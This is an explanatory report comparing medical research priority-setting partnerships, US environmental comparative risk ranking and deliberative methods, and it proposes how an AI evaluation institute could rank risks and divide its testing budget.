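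The specialist then checks whether research has already answered each question. A question stays on the list if no reliable systematic review from the past three years (a structured summary of all relevant studies) addresses it, or if such reviews show that the answer is uncertain. Answered questions come off the list but can still be useful, because they show that existing knowledge isn't reaching people. The dementia partnership passed its answered questions to the communications team of the Alzheimer's Society, a charity.

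The second survey ideally has no more than about 70 questions. People choose ten and, in some partnerships, rank them. Like the pairwise survey for OpenAI, this prevents people from calling everything urgent. The Alliance advises against asking people to rate each question on a scale because the scores come out too close together.

These surveys often draw more patients and carers than clinicians, or the reverse. The steering group therefore ranks the questions separately for each side, turns each rank into points and adds each question's two scores. The oral and dental health partnership had 38 questions, so each side's first choice earned 38 points and its last earned one.

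Giving patients and clinicians equal weight can still exclude a question that only one group values. If patients rank a question first of 38 and clinicians rank it last, it gets 39 points. A question that both rank 19th gets 40 points and finishes above it. The Alliance reports that combined scores have pushed questions important to one group off the shortlist. Some partnerships now send each group's own top ten to the workshop instead.

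### Type 2 diabetes: from 8,000 questions to ten

The type 2 diabetes partnership had one of the largest responses of any.

| Stage | People taking part | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | More than 2,500 | More than 8,000 submitted |
| Second survey | More than 1,500 | 114 |
| Final workshop | At most 30, under the Alliance's guidance | 24 at the start, ten at the end |

The specialist reduced the submitted questions to 114, about one for every 70. The steering group worried that this was too many for a survey but kept them all, reasoning that people who had responded in such numbers would tolerate a long list.

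In the second survey, patients and clinicians disagreed so much that the steering group decided not to combine their scores. It shortlisted the top tens of the different groups, which gave 23 questions. It then looked at the top ten of Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents and found one question not yet on the shortlist, which would otherwise have been dropped without discussion.

### The workshop

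The final ranking takes place at a one-day meeting of 12 to 30 people. It uses a version of the nominal group technique, in which everyone states a view before open discussion begins. The day usually runs as follows:

1. Before the meeting, each participant ranks all the shortlisted questions alone.
2. In three mixed groups, each person in turn names the three questions they consider most important and the three least important.
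3. Each group discusses the questions, which are on cards, and lays the cards out in order.
4. The organisers add up the three groups' rankings.
5. Participants form new mixed groups and revise the combined order.
6. The organisers add up the rankings again, and the whole meeting settles the top ten, by a vote if necessary.

*Citizen and stakeholder led priority setting for long-term care research* describes a Canadian workshop of this kind, in which participants first gave their opinions without having to justify them. This guarantees quieter people a turn. Unlike in a Delphi study, participants know who said what, so a patient who contradicts a consultant must do so in person, but each can ask the other to explain.

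The organisers add up the rankings, and the question with the lowest total places first. As in the second survey, a question that some people rank first can place below one that everyone ranks fairly high, but here participants can notice this and change it in the second round.

The Alliance developed an online version during the Covid-19 pandemic. It typically covers 15 questions instead of about 25 and leaves out the final discussion, in which the whole meeting settles the order. Facilitators found that discussion hard to run without seeing people's body language.

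### Whether researchers and funders follow the lists

In *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) tested whether researchers were studying what patients and clinicians wanted studied. They took 149 priorities from the first 14 partnerships, which finished between 2007 and 2013, and found 126 mentions of treatments. They compared these with the treatments in random samples of 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial trials registered from 2003 to 2012 that recruited patients in the UK. The table uses the figures from their later correction.

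| Type of treatment | Partnerships' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| All others, such as psychological therapy, exercise, diet and social care | 59% | 32% | 3% |

The last column is unsurprising because companies sell drugs. The gap between 18% and 37% is more interesting because public funders and charities have no product to sell. Crowe and colleagues suggest that drug trials are also easier to design and interpret than trials of, say, psychological therapy. If so, medical researchers, like AI evaluators, neglect some questions because they are hard to study.

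The gap may be smaller than it looks. The "all others" row includes questions that name no specific treatment, such as which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, and drug trials might answer some of these. The trial registry also misses some kinds of research. The study is also not fully independent, because one of its authors, Katherine Cowan, is a senior adviser to the Alliance and co-wrote the original guidebook.

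Crowe and colleagues could not show whether the lists changed anything, because the trials and the partnerships took place over the same years. The James Lind Alliance's *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research* measured this more directly and found that 17% of top-ten priorities led to funded research, an average of 1.67 per list. Also counting steps such as a commissioning brief raises the share to 45%.

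Funders might have paid for some of this research without any list. A fair test would compare the top ten questions with those that reached the workshop but narrowly missed the list. The Alliance publishes the full ranking of each shortlist, so somebody could check whether questions ranked tenth attract funding more often than those ranked 11th.

At least one partnership seems to have changed what researchers studied. The asthma partnership gave breathing exercises high priority, and a randomised trial of them received funding as a result. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a national group of respiratory researchers, said the subject would never have emerged without the partnership.

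Elsewhere, research matches patients' priorities poorly. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* examined journals, trial registries and major funders, and found that only about 20% of clinical research addressed the top ten priorities of people on or near dialysis and their caregivers. Four of the ten received almost no attention. The 20% can't be compared with the Alliance's 17%, which is a share of priorities rather than of research.

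*What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with 20 people who knew 25 partnerships between them. The interviews suggest that funders act on priorities that fit their existing remit, culture and values, and that partnerships should put more effort into what happens after the ranking. However, 13 of the 20 had led a partnership and only one was a funder, so the study provides little evidence about why funders turn priorities down.

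A network of researchers in children's emergency medicine drew up its own list of 60 questions in 2015 without involving patients, and *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities* reports that studies have since addressed most of the initial priorities. The network could act on its list more easily because its members had chosen questions they could study themselves. The contrast suggests that a joint ranking has more effect when the organisation with the budget commits to acting on it before the ranking starts.

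### Who takes part and who steers

Respondents to both surveys select themselves. In a Dutch partnership on juvenile arthritis, people with more education were overrepresented online, so the organisers put paper forms in clinics. They also held discussion groups with children aged 10 to 13, who contributed about 90 questions and later ranked the merged list. The children's top two questions reached the final ten. One had dropped out during the workshop, and an important argument for bringing it back was that the children had ranked it first.

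Workshops are too small to represent all patients. The workshop described in *Setting research priorities for management and treatment of hyperhidrosis* (excessive sweating) had 18 participants. The Alliance considers a balance between patients and clinicians more important than having each participant be representative.

Neutral facilitators are meant to stop clinicians from dominating. At the October 2025 workshop described in *Research Priorities for Children With Food Allergy*, three of the Alliance's advisers led the discussions while two of the researchers watched and took notes. Adapted versions of the method can lose this protection. In *Research priorities for back pain* (2026), the two project leaders moderated the workshop themselves, and outsiders can't check whether they did so fairly.

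Participants already rank the questions privately before the meeting. If they did so again at the end, the organisers could see whether patients' rankings had moved towards clinicians' more than the reverse.

The steering group probably has more influence than the facilitators, because it decides what reaches the workshop. *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership* (Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues, 2020) concludes from interviews that uncertainties in the process may affect which priorities emerge. For example, some partnerships shorten their lists by counting submissions. The stillbirth partnership gave lower priority to questions from a single person or group. The dementia partnership removed questions that only one or two people had raised, after helpline staff had looked for any that mattered to marginalised groups.

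Such a rule would be dangerous for a list of AI risks. A content moderator or an engineer at an AI company, for example, may be the only person able to see a risk, and therefore the only one to report it. Experts should judge a rare submission by whether it describes a credible path to harm.

### Broad questions

Merging questions can also remove the details that made them useful. The scoliosis partnership received questions about whether curvature of the spine can be prevented by treatments such as spinal braces, a drug called trihexyphenidyl, and hip shorts worn at night by children with cerebral palsy. It merged them into one question about the best strategies for prevention, which gave physiotherapy, orthotics, alternative treatments, diet and exercise as examples but did not mention drugs.

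The Alliance accepts this loss of detail. It treats the top ten as areas for research and expects partnerships to work out precise studies with funders afterwards. Workshop participants could hardly rank hundreds of narrow questions, so broad wording makes sense. But it also lets a funder support almost any study of prevention and claim to have followed the list, which makes the 17% figure harder to interpret.

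An evaluator would have the same trouble with an entry such as "AI and mental health". It could keep the original submissions attached to each entry, as the Alliance does, and have specialists propose two or three specific tests before the workshop, so that participants know what they are voting to fund.

### Whether two workshops would agree

The James Lind Alliance acknowledges that different people on a different day could produce a different top ten. It is largely unknown how much the list would change. Giving the same shortlist to two separate workshops would test this. If each workshop chose ten of 25 questions at random, they would agree on four on average, so an overlap of four or five would be no evidence of a shared view, while eight or nine would be reassuring.

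By publishing the first-round rankings, partnerships could show roughly how much the result depends on who is in which group, without running a second workshop. In that round, the three small groups rank the same questions separately, and the organisers enter all three rankings in a spreadsheet. The second round is less informative because every group starts from the same combined order.

### Using the method for AI risks

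AI evaluators could most usefully borrow the order of the steps. Specialists first remove the questions that research has already answered, and then patients and clinicians rank the remaining ones together in the same room. The specialists do not remove a question because it is hard to study. Under OpenAI's criteria, by contrast, a risk that nobody can measure cannot be placed in the top tier, however much it worries people.

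For AI, a question would count as "already answered" only if a valid test exists and somebody regularly runs it on new models. The Alliance accepts reviews up to three years old, but METR's tasks became too easy for the newest models within months. When a concern already has a good test in regular use, the evaluator could publish the results for the people who raised it and spend its money elsewhere.

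People who deal with the harms at work, such as fraud investigators, teachers and hospital doctors, could take the role of clinicians. Researchers who build evaluations would explain and check the entries but not vote. This would avoid a weakness of the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, in which many respondents rated fields they worked in.

The method is less suited to harms that nobody has experienced. Patients and clinicians can meet as equals because both know the condition they are discussing. Neither the public nor specialists have experienced a loss of control over an AI system, but the specialists would do most of the explaining and could easily dominate the discussion. A joint workshop therefore seems most useful for harms that people already encounter in daily life, such as overreliance, fraud and discrimination.

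A partnership usually takes 12 to 18 months to agree its priorities, which is too long for AI, but an evaluator with paid staff could move faster. Hardly anyone works on a partnership full time, and the two surveys take only three to five months in total. Paid staff could do much of the merging and checking while the first survey is still open.

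## Ranking environmental risks in the United States

Unlike partnerships in the James Lind Alliance, which rank questions and then have to persuade others to pay for the research, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had its own budget to divide. In 1986 its head, Lee Thomas, asked the staff to compare the problems the agency might deal with, and about 75 managers and specialists ranked 31 of them. The resulting report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), showed that the agency's spending followed public opinion more closely than it followed the staff's ranking. Over the next decade, dozens of states and cities ran "comparative risk projects" that tried to bring expert and public views together. These projects often changed participants' views but had very little effect on spending.

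### How the staff ranked 31 problems

Morgenstern (1987), who directed the EPA office that produced the study, describes its method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*. Four groups worked for about nine months, one each on cancer, other health risks, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damage to materials. Each group made its own ranking, and nobody tried to combine the four.

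The groups had much less data than they had hoped. For toxic air pollutants, for example, they had reasonably good information on about 30 chemicals, which together posed a moderately high health risk. Hundreds or even thousands of other chemicals might belong in the same category. The staff had to guess whether the 30 were a small part of the problem or the EPA had studied the worst chemicals first. Their confidence in the final rankings doesn't show that they guessed right.

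The staff ranked only the risk that remained under existing controls. A problem could therefore rank low because the EPA was already spending heavily on it, as with industrial water pollution. Cutting that spending might bring the risk back. Similarly, an AI risk that looks small because of safeguards might grow if those safeguards were removed.

They also ignored how easy or expensive each risk would be to reduce, and whether it was voluntary, familiar or fairly distributed. Morgenstern says leaving out how controllable the risks were made the work manageable. It also made the project less threatening to the participants, because the results could not be read directly as budget recommendations.

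### Where the staff, the public and the budget disagreed

Morgenstern compared the rankings with national opinion polls and with the EPA's own effort. The polls' categories do not exactly match the staff's.

| Problem | Risk according to EPA staff | Public concern | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
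| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |
| Consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Medium | Low |
| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | High | High | Low |

The last row is an exception to the pattern. Both the staff and the public worried about chemical accidents, but the EPA made little effort to address them. Public concern evidently did not automatically lead to spending.

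Public concern mostly reached the EPA's budget through Congress, which passed a separate law for each problem that alarmed voters. Congress's audit office, the GAO, noted that the EPA worked under about a dozen environmental statutes, often with different philosophies and standards, and so had little room to set agency-wide priorities. Morgenstern adds that the EPA could not excuse missing a legal goal by saying it had been working on something more important.

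Global warming is the clearest case where following the polls would have been a mistake. But the staff's list also had serious gaps, which a second group of experts soon pointed out.

### The Science Advisory Board's review

In 1989 the new head of the EPA, William Reilly, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the study. The board set up a committee of 39 scientists and other experts from universities, state governments, industry and public interest groups. *Reducing Risk* (1990), the committee's report, praised the staff for making the comparison but criticized the list.

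The staff had defined the 31 problems to match existing laws and programmes, so they compared pollutants with sources of pollution, such as mining waste, and with groups of people, such as workers. They also left out habitat destruction and the loss of genetic diversity, for which the EPA had no programme, and better scoring could not have corrected these omissions.

The board sorted problems affecting ecosystems and welfare into three tiers and did not produce another full ranking. It placed habitat destruction, species loss, ozone depletion and climate change in the highest tier, and oil spills and groundwater pollution in the lowest. The four problems in the highest tier affect very large areas and would take a long time to reverse, so the board expected them to stay there even after the data improved.

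The board found that the data firmly supported a high ranking for only four areas of risk to human health: outdoor air pollution, workers' exposure to chemicals, indoor pollution and contaminated drinking water. It did not rank the others low, because more data might show that some of them were also serious. A list of AI risks could likewise separate risks that are probably small from those whose size is not yet known.

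The board wanted resources to go to the greatest risks and hoped to improve public understanding of the science. But it also accepted that public views reflect values such as justice and equity, which government has a duty to protect, and that science alone should not settle policy. According to the EPA Journal (1991), Reilly used the report's release to start a national debate on how far science should set priorities.

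### Citizens and experts in the state projects

The states were more willing than the EPA to follow the board's advice to listen to the public. In *Comparative Risk*, Gutenson counted 39 completed or continuing projects by 1997. She worked in the EPA division that supported the projects.

Vermont began by asking residents which problems they considered most serious and what made them objectionable. Richard Minard, who directed the project, describes it in Resources' *Comparative Risk and the States* (1996). A citizens' committee drew on eleven public forums and more than 400 survey responses to set seven criteria for judging how each problem affected residents' lives. The criteria were fairness, economic well-being, natural beauty, recreation, community life, peace of mind and the interests of future generations. The committee found fairness remarkably easy to apply. The economists had more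 trouble with economic well-being, because they could price only part of the damage and rarely trusted the totals.

Other states divided the work differently, as Jones, in *Can Comparative Risk Be Used to Develop Better Environmental Decisions?* (1997), reports:

| State | How citizens and experts worked together | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | One committee from industry, government, environmental and community groups directed every step | It took three years, and the committee overhauled its ranking method within three hours of starting to use it |
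| Michigan | Scientists, citizens and agency staff sat on separate committees | The ranking was quicker, which left more time to discuss remedies |
| Ohio | A public committee guided the analysis and published a draft ranking for comment | The comments led it to change some criteria and the final ranking |
| California | A technical team assessed the risks while other groups studied environmental justice, economics and education | By 1997 nobody had produced a ranking |

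Jones, who ran an institute that worked on such projects, concludes that their usefulness depended more on who took part than on how technically sound the ranking was. He bases this on years of observation, not a measured comparison, but he reasons sensibly that people may ignore the results of a technical process they took no part in.

Participants in most projects ended up with views closer to those of the EPA staff than to those in the polls. According to Minard, they concluded that hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks posed relatively low risks. Evidence and discussion may therefore have narrowed the gap between public and expert views. However, the participants were not a representative sample, and officials and technical specialists supplied most of their information.

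### What happened to the budgets

*Environmental priority-setting through comparative risk assessment* (Feldman et al., 1999) reviewed project reports and surveyed participants. Many projects had ranked their risks successfully, but few had worked out how to reduce them. None had documented a working system for acting on its priorities. The main gains were greater awareness, agreement among groups that had seldom worked together, and new ways of involving the public.

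Jones looked for money moving from a low risk to a high one and found none, even in Washington State and Seattle, where the agencies' leaders had used their influence to change priorities after the ranking. Both he and Gutenson had reason to present the projects favourably, which makes their agreement that large shifts in spending were not typical somewhat more credible.

The projects did have smaller effects. Gutenson credits them with new indoor air programmes in Vermont and Hawaii, and with several laws in Washington State, including its Clean Air Act of 1991. Minard reports that Washington's Department of Ecology used its ranking to decide where budget cuts would do the least damage. This is compatible with Jones's finding, since an agency can choose its cuts carefully without spending the savings on a higher risk.

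At the federal level, Gutenson reports that 18% of the EPA's proposed budget went to higher-risk areas in 1993 and about 30% in 1994. The increase is large, but it covers a single year, and she does not show that the rankings caused it. The figures also depend on which EPA activities count as higher-risk. Her list has 12 areas, including drinking water and wetlands.

Jones gives two reasons why so little money moved. Projects usually planned to study costs and feasibility in a second stage, but did so less rigorously than the ranking and then abandoned the exercise. Legislatures and agencies also continued to base budgets on programmes that already had staff and legal duties. Medical research funders similarly tend to act on patients' priorities that fit their existing remit.

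The two projects that Jones considers closest to real priority-setting avoided this obstacle. In northeast Ohio, participants looked for problems on which no government agency was taking the lead. In Norfolk, Virginia, participants aimed only to clean up the Elizabeth River, and their agreement attracted almost $1 million. An AI evaluator would therefore do better to rank risks before hiring a permanent team for each one.

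### Why lay and expert rankings differ

Psychologists such as Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic have studied attitudes to technological risks since the 1970s. They found that people tend to judge a hazard as more serious if they dread it, find it unfamiliar, cannot control it, or have it unfairly imposed on them by others. Lay people's judgments differ from experts' only partly because lay people don't know how many deaths each hazard causes. When researchers asked lay people to estimate annual deaths, their answers roughly followed the statistics, but their ratings of "risk" also depended on other things.

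If radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in basements, and a chemical waste dump each caused one cancer death in a town every ten years, they would be equal by the measure that the EPA's cancer group used. But a homeowner can test for radon and ventilate the basement, while the dump's neighbours cannot remove it, and the company that saved money by dumping the waste bears none of the danger. A resident who knows all the figures could still reasonably want the government to deal with the dump first.

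Unfamiliarity can also be a good reason for concern, because estimates for a new hazard are more likely to be badly wrong. Dread is harder to assess because it may reflect a real feature of the hazard, such as the chance of many deaths at once, or it may come from a frightening news story. Some lay judgements are mistaken, and a person who wants the dump cleaned up first because they wrongly believe it kills hundreds of people a year needs better information.

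Experts make value judgements too. The Science Advisory Board asked whether a risk to old people is more or less serious than one to infants, and whether cancer is worse than damage to fertility. Experts cannot answer either question by measurement. Counting every death equally is defensible, but it is also a value judgement.

Part of the 1987 gap between the EPA staff's ranking and public opinion came from the study's design. The staff deliberately left voluntariness, familiarity and fairness out of their ranking, then compared it with polls in which people could consider all three. The MIT panel's severity scale for AI risks similarly left out emotional dependence, which counts as part of overreliance.

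### The Carnegie Mellon method

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method that gives lay people the experts' facts and leaves the weighing to them. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, explain that earlier exercises had described risks in widely varying ways, and that nobody had tested whether their rankings were valid or reproducible. The method works as follows:

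1. Experts define the risks and choose the attributes that matter, such as expected deaths and how well science understands the hazard.
2. They describe every risk on a summary sheet with the same layout.
3. Each participant studies the sheets and ranks the risks alone.
4. Participants discuss the risks in small groups, and each group agrees on a ranking.
5. Participants rank the risks again on their own, which shows whether the discussion persuaded them.

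RAND's *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* notes that findings about risk perception shaped the design. The sheets can include control and uncertainty alongside deaths, so participants do not have to express these concerns through their estimates of harm.

To test the method, Florig and colleagues invented a middle school with 22 health and safety risks. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (2001), Morgan, DeKay and colleagues had 218 risk managers rank risks at this school in two ways. In the "holistic" procedure, participants put the risks in order directly. In the "multiattribute" procedure, they said how much each attribute mattered, and the researchers calculated a ranking from their answers.

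In an invented example of the calculation, each risk has separate scores from 0 to 100 for deaths, injuries and lack of control. Participant A gives these attributes weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, while Participant B gives them weights of 30%, 20% and 50%.

| Risk | Deaths | Injuries | Lack of control | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus crashes | 80 | 40 | 20 | 56 | 42 |
| Asbestos | 30 | 10 | 90 | 36 | 56 |
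| Sports injuries | 10 | 90 | 10 | 34 | 26 |

A's total for bus crashes is 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 20 = 56. The two participants accept the same facts but disagree about what to deal with first, so more data would not resolve their disagreement. If A had put asbestos first in the direct ranking, that ranking would be inconsistent with the calculated totals. A might then realize that control matters more to them than they had said, or that they had misread a sheet.

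Morgan and colleagues found that the two procedures gave reasonably consistent rankings, both for individuals and for groups. Participants were highly satisfied with how their group made decisions and with the resulting ranking. Different people and groups also ranked the risks similarly, even though they did not always agree on which attributes mattered most. This is possible because a risk that is worse than another on every attribute ranks above it however the attributes are weighted.

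Consistency and agreement were lower for a set of "high-variance" risks, probably because these scored high on some attributes and low on others. Many choices between AI risks involve similar trade-offs, such as weighing a rare catastrophe against a mild harm to millions of people. A panel ranking AI risks may therefore agree less than the good overall results suggest.

The participants were also professional risk managers, and nobody's budget depended on the outcome. A group of parents at a real school might have been less satisfied with a ranking that put their main worry last. According to *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, the US Department of Homeland Security has since used an extended version of the method to agree on the most serious cross-border threats, so it can work inside an agency with real decisions to make.

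### Whether to budget by risk or by remedy

Even a ranking that everyone accepts might be the wrong basis for a budget. Supporters and critics of the EPA's approach debated this in Annapolis, Maryland, in November 1992. The research institute Resources for the Future published the debate as *Worst Things First?* (1994), edited by Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding.

Supporters of ranking point out that agencies have limited money. The Science Advisory Board argued that if an agency spends it on small problems, people face needlessly high risks from the large ones. Critics would start from what society can do to avoid the harm. According to the encyclopedia article *Comparative Risk*, they called the rankings "quasi-scientific" and wanted pollution prevention to be the main criterion. In their view, comparing risks already presumes that some pollution is acceptable.

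The size of a risk is a poor guide to what money can achieve. Suppose one pollutant kills 1,000 people a year, and spending another $10 million to reduce it would save ten of them. A second pollutant kills 100, and the same sum would pay for a substitute that saves 60. An agency that spent the money on the first pollutant because it kills more people would save 50 fewer lives.

Morgenstern had partly anticipated this objection. He expected the first steps against a neglected risk, such as research and public education, to achieve more per dollar than further spending on a problem that already had a large programme. This is plausible, but he acknowledged that the EPA had not done the analysis to support it.

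Budgeting only by available remedies would favour whatever the agency already does, because established programmes have years of data on pollutants and control technology, while new problems have little. A ranking by risk can reveal that a serious problem has no remedy yet and that somebody should look for one. Prevention also costs money, and an agency that cannot prevent everything at once still has to choose where to begin.

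The two sides disagreed less than the book's title suggests. The Science Advisory Board told the EPA to look for the greatest opportunities to reduce risk, preferably through prevention. It did not recommend budgeting by the size of the risk alone. It examined 13 problems, nine of which had ranked high in 1987, and gave 60 examples of ways to reduce them. It proposed judging these options by how much risk each would remove, how likely it was to succeed, what it would cost and how quickly it could start.

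Minard found that the most effective state plans had compared alternative remedies in this way. Most projects never made this comparison, because it belonged to the second stage, which they tended to abandon. The rankings could then be used in political disputes beyond their original scope. Louisiana State University's law school describes *Unfinished Business* as a later "cudgel" in the fight to require cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections, although the report did not cover costs.

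## A combined procedure, from list to budget

Most of the American comparative risk projects stopped at a ranking. An AI evaluator can avoid this by planning the whole route from list to budget before it starts:

1. Experts and the public list risks separately. The evaluator merges the lists and estimates how many risks both groups missed.
2. The evaluator's staff write down a path to harm for each risk.
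3. Test builders give each risk a date by which a valid test could exist.
4. Experts estimate how probable each kind of harm is, and a representative sample of the public decides how much each kind matters.
5. The evaluator divides its budget and keeps a fixed share for grave risks that nobody can test yet.
6. It publishes the list and reopens it on a schedule.

The following example uses invented figures to show how the steps fit together. A national institute has 100 staff-months (a staff-month is one person's work for a month) to spend on evaluations in a year.

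### Estimating what both groups missed

The institute's experts list 24 risks. An open consultation, whose respondents do not see the experts' list, produces 15 after staff merge duplicates. Twelve risks are on both lists, so the combined list has 24 + 15 − 12 = 27 risks.

Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, gives an estimate of what is still missing. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. If 80% of a second catch carries marks, the first catch probably contained about 80% of all the fish. Here the experts had already listed 12 of the public's 15 risks, which is also 80%. If they found 80% of all risks, their 24 imply a total of 30:

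total = 24 × 15 / 12 = 30

Three risks would then be missing from both lists. This estimate is rough because the counts are so small. Within the usual margin of error, the total could be anywhere from the 27 already found to about 35.

A bigger problem is that the method assumes the two groups search independently. If they read the same news, they will find the same well-known risks and miss the same obscure ones. Suppose there are really 48 risks, of which newspapers often report 16:

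| | All risks | Experts list | Public lists | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often in the news | 16 | 16 | 11 | 11 |
| Rarely in the news | 32 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **48** | **24** | **15** | **12** |

The totals for the two groups are the same as before, so the formula still gives 30. But 21 risks are missing instead of three, and all of them are obscure.

This kind of shared blind spot is likely. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, note that people who list AI risks tend to start with familiar ones, such as privacy and security, and overlook indirect harms. They divided 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries into 11 teams and asked them to think of risks from companion chatbots. Some teams began with a list from AI practitioners, and the others with a list from AI models that each played someone with a stake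 in the chatbot, such as a user or a regulator. The teams given the AI models' list found more risks, including more that affect society as a whole. The study is small and the researchers were testing their own tool, but it suggests that the list people read first affects what they think of next, which is a good reason to keep the experts' list out of the consultation.

The estimate can also be too high. If experts look only for technical dangers and the public only for harms in daily life, the lists will share few entries even if together they cover nearly everything. The estimate also depends on how staff match entries. If they decide that two of the 12 matches pair different risks, the estimate rises from 30 to 36. Two people should therefore do the matching separately and compare their results.

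A third group with different sources of information offers a better check. The institute could ask staff at fraud helplines, hospital safety investigators and trade union representatives to name ten risks. If the merged list already contains nine of them, it probably covers about 90% of all the risks, which again suggests a total of 30. If it contains only six, the total may be closer to 45, and the institute should keep looking. However, a low estimate does not prove that the list is complete.

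### A written path and a test date

Next, staff write down how each of the 27 risks could lead to harm. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews methods from other industries that AI developers could use for this. Scenario analysis works forwards from a possible future to the risks in it. The fishbone method works backwards from a harm by repeatedly asking how it might occur. Bow tie analysis puts the risk in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, and adds the measures that could stop each.

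A path for overreliance in medicine might start when a hospital introduces an AI system for diagnosis. Doctors begin to look at its answer without first forming their own opinion, and over time they become worse at diagnosis. The system then makes a mistake in an unusual case, nobody notices, and the patient gets the wrong treatment. Asking doctors to record their own diagnosis first could break the path early, and a second opinion could break it late.

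A written path also shows where to test. If there is good evidence that doctors defer to the system but nobody has measured their skill, the evaluation should measure it. Members of the public should not have to write the whole path, because a content moderator may know one step well and nothing about the others. The institute removes a risk only if a necessary step is impossible, and it publishes the reason. In the example, three of the 27 risks fail this check and 24 remain.

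Each of the 24 then gets a date by which a valid test could exist, the main obstacle, and a named person responsible for removing it. The date should not reflect urgency. IARC's tiers of readiness are hard to interpret partly because they mix urgency with readiness. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) gives four criteria that can help define a valid test. The test should reflect real conditions, detect meaningful changes in performance, concern a specific path to harm, and follow sound measurement practice. A test that every new model passes does not meet the second criterion, even if it worked well a year earlier.

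A promised date is credible only if somebody has the money and staff to meet it. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a US federal framework that would require evaluations for severe risks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that the methods for many of these evaluations do not exist, particularly for loss of control and for AI systems that improve themselves. She argues that single sentences in the proposal call for years of work.

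In the example, 16 risks have a date within three years and eight do not. The experts and a representative sample of the public each choose three of the 16 for this year's budget. Both choose fraud. The experts add cyberattacks and biological misuse, and the public adds discrimination and overreliance, so five risk areas go forward. Because each group has its own three choices, neither can keep the other's main concern off the shortlist.

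### Who decides what

*Public participation in decision making* (Renn, Webler and colleagues, 1993) describes a three-step procedure that gives each group the task it does best. Organised interest groups say which consequences matter. Experts estimate how far each option would produce those consequences. Randomly chosen citizens then weigh the consequences against each other and recommend an option. The interest groups do not set the weights because they would be tempted to choose ones that favour the option they already want.

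West Germany used this procedure in a large study of energy policy that began in 1982. Thirteen interest groups named 141 criteria, and about 30 experts helped estimate how four energy scenarios would perform on them. Then 24 panels of about 25 citizens each spent four days evaluating the scenarios. The panels unanimously rejected the scenario with a high energy supply and preferred conservation. Only 20% of the people invited took part, and hardly any participants were self-employed. The study's reviewers valued the first two steps but disagreed about how much authority the citizens' recommendations should have on national questions.

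A smaller trial in New Jersey shows why experts should not guess what the public cares about. The state wanted to let residents design the rules for spreading sewage sludge on a research farm. Experts expected residents to worry about smell, traffic and groundwater, but the residents worried most that their farming community would get a reputation as a waste dump and that pollutants would damage the soil over many years. They distrusted the prepared programme, held their own meetings without the facilitators, and rejected the project. Renn and colleagues concluded that organisers should discuss the agenda with participants beforehand.

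For AI risks, experts would estimate the probabilities of harmful events and the public would decide how bad each kind of event is, much as in the Carnegie Mellon method. An institute short of time could collect the estimates with Renn's "Group Delphi", which takes one or two days. Experts work in groups of three or four, and the groups whose answers are furthest from the median must defend them in front of everyone. The experts lose their anonymity, but the organisers learn why the experts disagree.

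The US National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) supports this division only in part. It argues that a good decision requires "getting the right science" as well as getting the science right. Its example is a $6 million review, completed in 1994, of the health risks of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. The review concentrated on how much cancer different doses cause. People deciding whether to accept a waste incinerator might care more about other chemicals, property values, or whether their town already had too many toxic sites. The people affected should therefore help choose the questions before experts answer them. But the book also says that analysis and citizen involvement "are not separate steps to be carried out in sequence", whereas Renn's procedure does carry them out in sequence.

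#### Whether facts and values can be separated

This kind of sequence relies on experts to supply facts without making value judgements. The National Academies find such judgements at every stage of risk analysis, including defining the problem, choosing which outcomes to count and gathering information. For example, to estimate the probability that AI systems will wrongly refuse a million people a job, a loan or a benefit, experts first have to decide what "wrongly" means. If a recruitment tool rejects more older applicants because fewer of them have recent training, one expert may count this as discrimination and another may not. With the same data, the first might estimate a probability of 40% and the second 15%.

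Renn and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on separating the choice of criteria from the judgement of how each option performs. In practice, they soften this separation by letting citizens add criteria and question the experts' estimates, and by having experts and interest groups appear before the panels as witnesses.

The division can still be useful when the numbers depend partly on values, because it settles who has the final say on each one. The institute can check whether a disputed definition matters by calculating the budget with each estimate. If the budgets differ, the public sample should choose the definition; otherwise, the institute can leave the dispute unresolved this year.

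For events without precedent, an expert's estimate depends on which past events the expert considers comparable, and a public vote cannot settle which ones are. The institute should publish the range of estimates and the reasons for them.

### Dividing 100 staff-months

The institute first sets aside 20 staff-months for grave risks that it cannot yet test. It spends another 20 on quick screening tests, with four staff-months for each of the five risk areas. It uses the remaining 60 for full evaluations.

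Experts estimate the probability that each risk area will cause each of four defined events within three years. A public sample divides 100 points among the events according to how bad each would be. The definitions must state how many deaths or how much money each event involves, because people can't sensibly compare "deaths" with "money" otherwise. A second sample, perhaps from another country, gives different weights.

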